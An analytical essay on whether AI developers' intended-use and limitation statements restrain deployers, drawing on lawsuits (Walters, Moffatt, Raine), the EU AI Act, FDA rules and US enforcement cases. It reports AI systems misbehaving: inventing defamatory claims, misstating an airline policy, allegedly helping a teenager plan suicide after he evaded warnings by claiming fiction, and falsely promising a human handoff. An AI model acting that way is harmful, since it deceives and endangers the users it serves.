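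The standard of lawfulness also leaves out reliability. A model may do a legal task badly, and the developer may know this better than the customer. A government's election win has no bearing on whether Claude confuses civilians with soldiers too often to control a weapon. The department could help settle this part of the disagreement by publishing or sharing test results that show a model meets an agreed standard. Tests can't settle whether mass surveillance would be wrong even if the model worked perfectly. The government has a stronger claim to decide that question, although its claim is weaker where the law doesn't cover a use because legislators never anticipated the technology.

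The effect of a refusal also depends heavily on how many good alternatives the customer has. When several developers offer similar models, one company's refusal hinders the government little, and the government still sets policy. If only one model is good enough, a refusal comes close to the veto that Hegseth complained about. Hegseth was inconsistent on this point: he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but in the same meeting he threatened to compel it to supply Claude.

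Congress could resolve the matter more legitimately than either side by deciding when the military may use AI for surveillance or in weapons. A statute would apply to whichever model the department bought, so developers would no longer have to write the rules into their contracts. Until then, the two sides are closer than they appear from the lawsuit. Anthropic agreed that the department could buy from another company, and Judge Lin confirmed that it was free to choose its vendors. The two sides still disagree about whether the government may also penalise a company for refusing.

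The September ruling may affect how openly other developers refuse Pentagon demands. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that American companies now risk punishment for turning down such demands. A developer that fears this could accept the customer's terms in a private contract and leave its public policy unchanged.

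## Do the statements protect the developer more than they restrain the deployer?

A warning that doesn't change how a model is deployed can still help the developer in court, for example by showing that a customer accepted a risk or that an injured person broke the rules. Developers may therefore publish such statements mainly for legal protection.

### How contracts move the cost of an error

Meta's licence for its Llama models contains the standard protective clauses. Meta supplies the models "as is" under a warranty disclaimer, without promising that they work or suit any purpose. Another clause excludes Meta's liability for lost profits and indirect losses. The licensee must also indemnify Meta, which means paying Meta's costs if an outsider brings a claim over the licensee's use or distribution of the models.

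Suppose the insurer's chatbot runs on a Llama model and wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers a burst pipe. She sues the insurer, which may try to recover the money from the software company that built the chatbot. The software company would struggle to recover anything from Meta because of the disclaimer. If the customer sued Meta too, Meta could use the indemnity to make the software company pay.

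These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. The customer never accepted Meta's licence, so it does not stop her from suing Meta. If the software company goes bankrupt, its indemnity is worth little to Meta.

The clause that protects Meta by moving the cost to the software company may also restrain that company by making it more careful. If the chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss, the expected loss is £20,000 a year. Staff checks that cost £6,000 and halve the risk would cut the expected loss by £10,000. The company has reason to pay for the checks if it would bear the loss, but not if it can pass the loss to Meta.

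But the same clause gives Meta less reason to improve the model. That may be acceptable where the integrator can prevent the harm cheaply, for example by adding human review, but it works badly for faults that only the developer can correct through training. The software company also can't weigh the risk of a fault it doesn't know about, so an indemnity restrains it better when the developer also publishes specific limitations.

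### The radio host and the invented lawsuit

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which warnings helped a developer. Tedone (2026) explains in *AI one year on* that the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

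OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed at the start, arguing in part that its terms of use warned people about errors. The judge refused in January 2024, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). OpenAI won in May 2025, after the court saw evidence of what Riehl knew and believed.

That evidence was unusually favourable to OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. The terms of use also warned of inaccuracies, and Riehl admitted he knew the output was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.

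The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. An expert for OpenAI called the company's efforts to avoid errors and warn users industry-leading, and Walters did not challenge this evidence, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the decision at length. The court also rejected the idea that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Walters further weakened his case by conceding that he had suffered no actual damage.

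The case would probably have failed without any warnings, so it is a weak guide to how much protection they give. According to the blog, if such disclaimers were enough to defeat defamation claims, there would be no point in bringing the claims. The court's reasoning depended on a sceptical reader, so a harder case would involve an employer who believed the allegation and refused to hire Walters. A Georgia trial court's decision also does not bind courts elsewhere.

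The warnings may also have protected Walters. Riehl checked the story and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up. But he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, so he might have checked without the warnings.

### An airline and its chatbot

A company that deploys a chatbot may find it harder to disclaim responsibility for what the chatbot tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

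In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, after the airline refused a refund. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

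Having the correct policy one click away did not help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not safely rely on a limitation statement that its customers would find only on the developer's website.

It is less clear whether a prominent warning inside the chat would have protected the airline. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them. A company that submitted its terms might do better.

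The decision gives deployers a reason to read a developer's limitation statement before launch, since they may have to pay for the errors it describes. The incentive was small in this case, because an airline could save far more on staff than it would lose in occasional refunds of this size.

### The misuse defence in the Raine case

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him technical information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn.

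OpenAI replied that Adam's own conduct had caused or contributed to the harm. It called this conduct "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a passage that Futurism quotes. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists the terms that OpenAI accused him of breaking:

- People under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use ChatGPT.
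- Users may not use it for suicide or self-harm.
- Users may not bypass its safety measures.

OpenAI also cited a clause in its terms that limits its liability.

Besides citing its terms, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. His parents responded that he could easily get past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons, such as that he was creating a fictional character.

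Banning a use can undermine a developer's argument that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI's terms mention suicide, self-harm and attempts to bypass safeguards, so the company had evidently anticipated all three. The ban may still matter for other questions, such as how far a user's decisions contributed to the harm. But a teenager in crisis is unlikely to stop because of a clause in the terms of use, and the Raines' lawyers can argue that OpenAI should have designed the product with such users in mind.

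### Foreseeable misuse and safer designs

The Raines' claims draw on two principles of American product liability law, whose details vary by state. First, a maker has to consider how people will foreseeably use a product, including ways it told them not to. Second, a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. If a saw maker could add a cheap guard, a warning sticker may not be enough.

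Plaintiffs have started to apply these principles to chatbots. One complaint quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when used in ways OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a suit over the death of a user named Shamblin proposes safer alternatives, including ending conversations about self-harm and connecting users to effective crisis support. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing Shamblin over to a human but then continued the conversation.

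The plaintiffs in that case also argue that better warnings would have made Shamblin more sceptical and prompted him to seek help. This is compatible with their design claim, because a product can need both a safer design and a warning about the remaining risks.

A safer alternative also has to be reasonable. If ChatGPT ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, it would cut off novelists, researchers and some people who want help. OpenAI can argue that no filter separates these users perfectly from those in danger. The plaintiffs need to show that a better design was feasible and would probably have prevented the harm, but it does not have to be perfect.

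#### Whether a chatbot is a product

These principles may not apply if a chatbot is legally a service or a form of expression. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), classifying a chatbot as a product would expose its maker to a well-developed and often severe body of law. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360). In a related case, it denied having a duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reported in September.

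The plaintiffs did better in an earlier suit over another teenager's suicide, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in 2025. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not yet adopted a general rule on what makes an AI system defective or what duties its maker has.

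### The attorneys general suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed in eight state courts, but they share lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable in general.

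The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states claim that OpenAI created a false impression of safety, partly through its app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also accuse it of failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

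OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company had introduced features for teenagers in August. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. By comparison, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023.

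These suits are a different kind of threat to a developer that relies on disclaimers. A consumer protection claim depends heavily on the overall impression a company gives, so a warning in the terms of use may give OpenAI little protection if its public messages convinced parents that the product was safe. Turnitin and Amazon also mixed cautious advice with more encouraging messages, and under this theory the encouraging messages could matter more as evidence.

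Florida has attacked such a message directly in court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, cites OpenAI's page on parental controls at the start and responds, "Not so." In November, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents and similarly accused the company of giving false assurances about how it tested models.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI misled consumers in the eight states. Florida's case is further along, but *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports only a September ruling on which court should hear it. Florida then asked for a temporary order imposing safeguards on ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*).

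If the states win, developers could respond by fixing their products, describing faults more openly or adding longer disclaimers. The court orders the states want would push OpenAI towards fixing its products, while penalties alone would leave it more choice.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive leaves less room for disclaimers. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. In some circumstances a court can presume a defect, for example when a company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.

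Courts must consider a product's instructions and warnings, but also how people will foreseeably use it. According to the directive's introductory text, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. The previous directive, from 1985, already contained that ban, but it was uncertain how far that directive covered software.

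For example, suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient in France to take a dangerous dose of a drug. If the chatbot is defective, the patient can claim against its manufacturer even if the terms of use say not to rely on its medical advice. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. The two companies can still agree who pays in the end, so indemnities keep much of their value.

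The directive has large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It would not cover Moffatt's air fare, the harm to Walters' reputation, or a loan wrongly refused by a biased model. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is not exempt.

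### Is legal protection the main purpose?

Some evidence fits that explanation. Liang and colleagues found that the limitations sections for popular models contain disclaimers more often than they describe a weakness of the model.

Other statements are harder to explain as legal protection. Anthropic kept two restrictions on military use at a cost it estimates at billions of dollars, though it would have lost no legal protection by letting the department choose its own lawful uses. OpenAI's warning that Whisper invents text is specific enough to be useful, but it also gives a future plaintiff proof that the company knew about the fault.

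But a specific warning can also protect a developer legally, because it helps the developer answer a claim that it failed to warn. So the wording alone is not enough to tell why a developer wrote it. Internal drafts and emails would be better evidence, and lawsuits such as the Raines' may make some of them public. A developer that mainly wanted legal protection would have little reason to follow up when it learned that a customer was ignoring the statement.

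The developer's motive also doesn't determine the effect on customers. A hospital's lawyers might limit an AI scribe because of a disclaimer that OpenAI wrote purely to protect itself. Researchers could find out how often this happens by comparing companies that use the same model under different contracts. If companies that must pay for errors add more safeguards than companies whose supplier pays, liability is probably restraining them. If companies narrow their plans after reading a specific warning, even when someone else would pay for errors, the information in the warning is affecting them.

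The new directive allows another test because it strengthens claims for physical injury but does not cover purely financial loss. Researchers could compare medical chatbots with credit-scoring tools before and after December 2026. If developers redesign the medical products but leave the credit tools with the same disclaimers, that would suggest they had been relying on disclaimers where the law let them. The comparison would have to account for the EU AI Act, which also regulates many of these systems.

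## Which laws turn an intended-use statement into a duty?

Courts usually consider a warning only after someone claims to have been harmed. A regulator can act earlier by requiring a company to state what its product is for and its customers to keep to that use. The EU AI Act will do both for the systems it classes as high-risk, but not before December 2027. In the United States, intended use has comparable legal force mainly for drugs and medical devices. For other AI products, American authorities have mostly relied on general consumer protection law.

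### How the intended purpose decides which rules apply

The Act places most duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. The software company is the provider of the insurer's chatbot. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, sales material and other statements, so an advertisement can count as much as the manual.

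A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. Many consequential uses fall outside both groups. For example, the Annex III entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a chatbot that refuses claims for burst pipes would not be high-risk.

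Two products built on the same model can be classified differently. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that corrects a learner's pronunciation is not high-risk, but a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide final grades.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for almost any use. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

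The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers explicitly promote their systems for recruitment or legal research, and they would have to stop or meet the high-risk requirements. This gives them a strong reason to make their statements consistent, but it may also lead them to exclude useful applications they would have been willing to support.

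The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and does not seem to have issued a final version yet.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use, even if the manual forbids the misuse.

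### What the provider writes and the deployer must follow

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends similar contents for a model card, but Article 13 makes providing this information a legal duty.

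Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to those instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must tell the provider and suspend use. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits.

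The American hospital software rule only required vendors to provide information, which hospitals could ignore. Under Article 26, a deployer can break the law by failing to follow the instructions, even if it never opened them. Hospitals and employers therefore have a reason to read the instructions before buying, while they can still choose a product whose conditions they can meet.

A provider could respond by writing instructions that protect it but nobody can realistically follow. For example, it could sell a tool for sorting thousands of job applications and require a recruiter to read every application in full. Any customer that saved time with the tool would probably have broken the instructions, and the provider could use that as evidence against the customer. Regulators would need to compare the instructions with how the provider sells the product, as the Commission's draft does for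 intended purpose.

### What model developers must tell integrators

An integrator can write accurate instructions only if it understands the model inside its product. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include:

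- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can be part of
- the acceptable use policy that applies
- the licence
- the technical requirements for integrating the model
- information about the data used to train and test it

The list has no separate entry for known faults, so a developer might describe limitations only in general terms and argue that this is enough for an integrator to understand the model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption covers some of the models whose documentation is most likely to get lost between developer and user.

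Under Commission guidance from July 2025, an integrator that retrains a model becomes its legal developer only if the retraining exceeds a computing threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts that threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. Most integrators use far less, but they are still fully responsible for any high-risk system they build.

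### The reward for excluding high-risk uses

If a company makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, Article 25 makes that company the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as holding whoever controls a system accountable for it.

The original provider must still help the new one. The amended law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires it to supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, where these are relevant to compliance. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), spelled out these items and added failure to cooperate to the violations that can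 lead to fines.

The original provider does not have these duties if it "has clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion can therefore keep the provider's own product out of the high-risk category and remove its obligation to help anyone who ignores the exclusion.

This could restrain integrators, because a company without the original provider's documentation may be unable to show that its product meets the requirements, and so may drop the plan or choose a supplier that supports the use. But a company that goes ahead anyway will know less about how the system fails, and the people it evaluates will bear the consequences. The exemption is reasonable if regulators catch most such companies before launch, but otherwise it leaves them without information where it is most needed.

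Another paragraph of Article 25 partly fills the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with any company that supplies a model or other component for it on the information and technical access the provider needs. The requirement has no exception for suppliers that have excluded high-risk use. It also covers open-source general-purpose models, although it is unclear how the developer of a freely downloadable model would sign an agreement with an integrator it doesn't know about.

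### Who owes what for a CV-ranking product

Suppose a software company uses a general chat model to build a product that ranks CVs, and a retailer buys the product to recruit shop staff. The model developer's policy, like OpenAI's current one, prohibits automated hiring decisions without human review.

The product would be high-risk under the draft guidelines. *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the Commission's examples of high-risk systems. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not systems that profile people, and ranking applicants on their skills and experience almost certainly counts as profiling. The software company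 couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the ranking between several small programs, because the Commission would assess them together.

Once the rules apply, the duties would fall as follows:

| Company | Main duties | Where in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the chat model | Tell the software company what the model can and cannot do, and pass on the use policy; agree in writing on further information and access | Articles 53 and 25 |
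| Software company, as provider | Assess risks, test the product, document it, design it for human oversight and write the instructions | Articles 8 to 16 |
| Retailer, as deployer | Follow the instructions, assign a competent reviewer, monitor the rankings, keep logs and tell applicants about the system | Article 26 |

The developer may know, for instance, that its model gives lower ratings to CVs with employment gaps. It should tell the software company, which should test for the problem, reduce it and describe what remains in the instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to check every low-ranked CV with a gap, the retailer has to have someone do it. A limitation that might have stayed on the developer's website would then affect how a shop manager treats an applicant. Any of the three companies could still fail to do its part, but a regulator could investigate them all.

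Now suppose the retailer automatically rejects the bottom half of applicants, although the instructions require a recruiter to review each rejection. Today, the developer would probably never find out. Under Article 26, a regulator could ask for the logs and the names of the reviewers, and fine the retailer if nobody had reviewed the rejections.

If the software company had repackaged the developer's finished chat assistant instead of building on the model, the developer might try to use the exemption in Article 25. But its policy doesn't clearly exclude high-risk use, because it forbids only unsupervised hiring decisions, and ranking applicants is high-risk even with supervision. To use the exemption, the developer would need to prohibit all evaluation of job applicants and stop advertising the assistant to recruiters.

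A harder case is a shop manager who pastes 40 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. If the chatbot's provider had consistently excluded this use, the shop might become the provider of a high-risk system and have to test and document it, which few shops could do. It is uncertain whether a single improvised request modifies a system's intended purpose, but the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should give more detail. If one request is enough, the rule would probably lead large employers to block such use, while small shops might not know the rule exists.

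### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The current dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of intended purpose, and the Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, on what model developers must tell integrators |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent |
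| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 25 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Without the others, companies would have found it difficult to show compliance, but the delay leaves people who apply for jobs in the meantime without the protection.

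The high-risk rules won't apply to a system on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, one unit of the same type and model having gone on sale in time is enough. A software company could therefore launch its CV ranker in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

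The loophole may be smaller in practice. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that companies frequently change AI systems and apply them in new contexts. An integrator that wanted to keep the exemption might have to keep using an old model while its competitors moved to better ones. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design.

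The new bans on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, depend less on what a provider says. A provider can't sell a system intended to make such images. It also can't sell a general image tool without reasonable and adequate safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use the tool to make them. The safeguards can include usage restrictions, but they must also include technical measures that reliably prevent the images. A provider that only adds a prohibition to its licence, as many developers of open image models have done, would therefore not meet the requirement.

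### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device's intended use mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. It then reviews most moderate-risk and high-risk devices for that use before they go on sale. A maker breaks the law if it promotes a device for a substantially different use without a further review. Doctors may still use the device for other purposes, known as off-label use, because Congress has barred the FDA from interfering with such decisions about individual patients.

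Suppose the FDA clears an AI tool to find signs of stroke in brain scans of adults. The maker is not allowed to advertise it for children. But a doctor with a 15-year-old patient and no better tool may use it, and will be accountable for the decision if it falls below the standard of medical care. From 2028, a hospital using a high-risk device would have its own duty under the EU Act to follow the instructions.

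Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that 21% of the use of 160 widely prescribed drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. These figures are old and cover drugs rather than devices, but they show that even a statement backed by a regulator fails to constrain many users if the law binds only the seller.

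A comparable rate for AI devices would be harder to measure. Drug researchers can compare each prescription with the patient's diagnosis. A patient's record may not show that a doctor consulted an AI tool, let alone whether the patient was in the group the FDA had cleared the tool for.

The freedom to depart from a label is useful because makers often don't test products on children or people with rare diseases. But it relies on users having professional training and a duty to the patient. A retailer's hiring manager has no comparable training or duty, so the EU's stricter rule is easier to justify for a CV ranker than for a hospital scanner.

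### Rite Aid and the vendor's disclaimer

US regulators can act against a company that uses a tool carelessly, even without a law on AI deployment. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of recklessly using face recognition in hundreds of stores. The system compared shoppers with a database of people the company associated with theft or other misconduct.

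Rite Aid's first vendor said in writing that it did not vouch for the software's accuracy and took no responsibility for false identifications. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid deployed the software anyway without asking whether anyone had tested it. According to the FTC, the system sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country, and false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

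Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports that the proposed settlement would bar Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The vendor's disclaimer was a standard legal clause that didn't describe any particular weakness, but the FTC treated it as a warning that should have prompted Rite Aid to investigate. A company that reads such a clause and does nothing may therefore be creating evidence against itself.

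The case settled, so no court ruled on how much a deployer must do after receiving a disclaimer. Rite Aid had also failed in many other ways, according to the complaint. A company that tested a system and found acceptable results before deploying it would be in a much stronger position, even if its vendor had given the same disclaimer.

### Texas and the one-in-100,000 claim

Texas acted further up the supply chain, against Pieces Technologies, which makes AI software that drafts clinical summaries. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software, which the company advertised as having a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that the company might have violated Texas consumer protection law.

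Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers. If the claimed error rate is accurate and refers to summaries, fewer than about 54 of them would have contained a severe error. A hospital can't judge that number without knowing what counts as severe and how the company looked for errors.

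In a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed either to explain such measures clearly in its advertising or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* adds that hospital staff were to learn how far they should rely on the products. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, also told hospitals to consider whether AI products were appropriate and to train their employees accordingly.

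Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it sooner. It requires Pieces to publish a better limitation statement, but the hospitals don't have to change how they use the software.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems, as well as annual impact assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops both requirements and keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping.

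Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general also has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, so companies may have little time to study the rules.

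Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A large employer could treat a single penalty as a minor expense, but the total could grow quickly if each rejected applicant counted as a separate violation. The developer and deployer duties exclude medical devices that the FDA oversees, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

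Intended use also affects who is liable under the new law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the bill divides liability by fault and makes a developer liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If a developer clearly and consistently advised against using its general chatbot to rank job applicants, and a retailer did so anyway, the retailer would probably bear the liability alone. If the developer had advertised the chatbot to recruiters, excluding that use in its terms would be much less likely to protect it.

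## What would make a statement more than a disclaimer?

Laws such as the EU AI Act can require companies to follow a developer's statement, but only for some products. Developers, buyers and hosts have other ways to give a statement force, and research on drugs and food offers some guidance on which are likely to work.

### What warnings achieve elsewhere

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the user, and they rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. The maker of a toxic drain cleaner, for example, could switch to a harmless ingredient, add a child-resistant cap or print "keep away from children" on the label. The label comes last because, unlike the cap, it works only if a parent reads it and acts on it every time.

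AI developers have similar options. To stop an image model from producing sexual images of real people, a developer could keep sexual images out of the training data, block such requests or prohibit them in a use policy. An intended-use or limitation statement is a warning, so an engineer would expect it to be the least effective option.

Drug warnings have had very uneven effects. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, the most serious kind, and the maker wrote to doctors. In *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (2000), Smalley, Shatin and colleagues compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after these warnings. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by two percentage points at each site,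 from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28% and from 60% to 58%. In 2000 the maker ended general US sales and kept the drug available only through a restricted programme.

Warnings that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people had a much larger effect. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied records from 11 American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% lower among adolescents than the earlier trend predicted, and about 15% lower among older adults, whom the warnings did not concern. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents. Other researchers disputed that measure, but the study raises the possibility that a warning can deter people from treatment they need.

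To follow the cisapride warning, doctors had to check each patient against a long list of conditions and medicines, but they could respond to the antidepressant warning, which the press covered heavily, by simply prescribing less. Most AI limitation statements are more like the cisapride warning, because they set technical conditions that few people outside the field have heard of.

### When writing a statement changes the writer

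A disclosure can work even if few customers read it, because a company may improve its product to avoid publishing an embarrassing fact. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies of food labelling and found that labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6%. Manufacturers also cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64%, although only a few of the studies measured this.

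A small example from AI is DocML, which Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) built and describe in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. It displays the sections of a model card beside a data scientist's code, explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples and points out empty sections before the user exports the card.

The researchers gave 16 data scientists an incomplete model card with three planted errors. Eight of them used DocML, and all 16 had heard about the model card proposal beforehand. They had about 40 minutes each to choose a model, build another and update the documentation. Three people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race and ethnicity, and nobody in the other group did.

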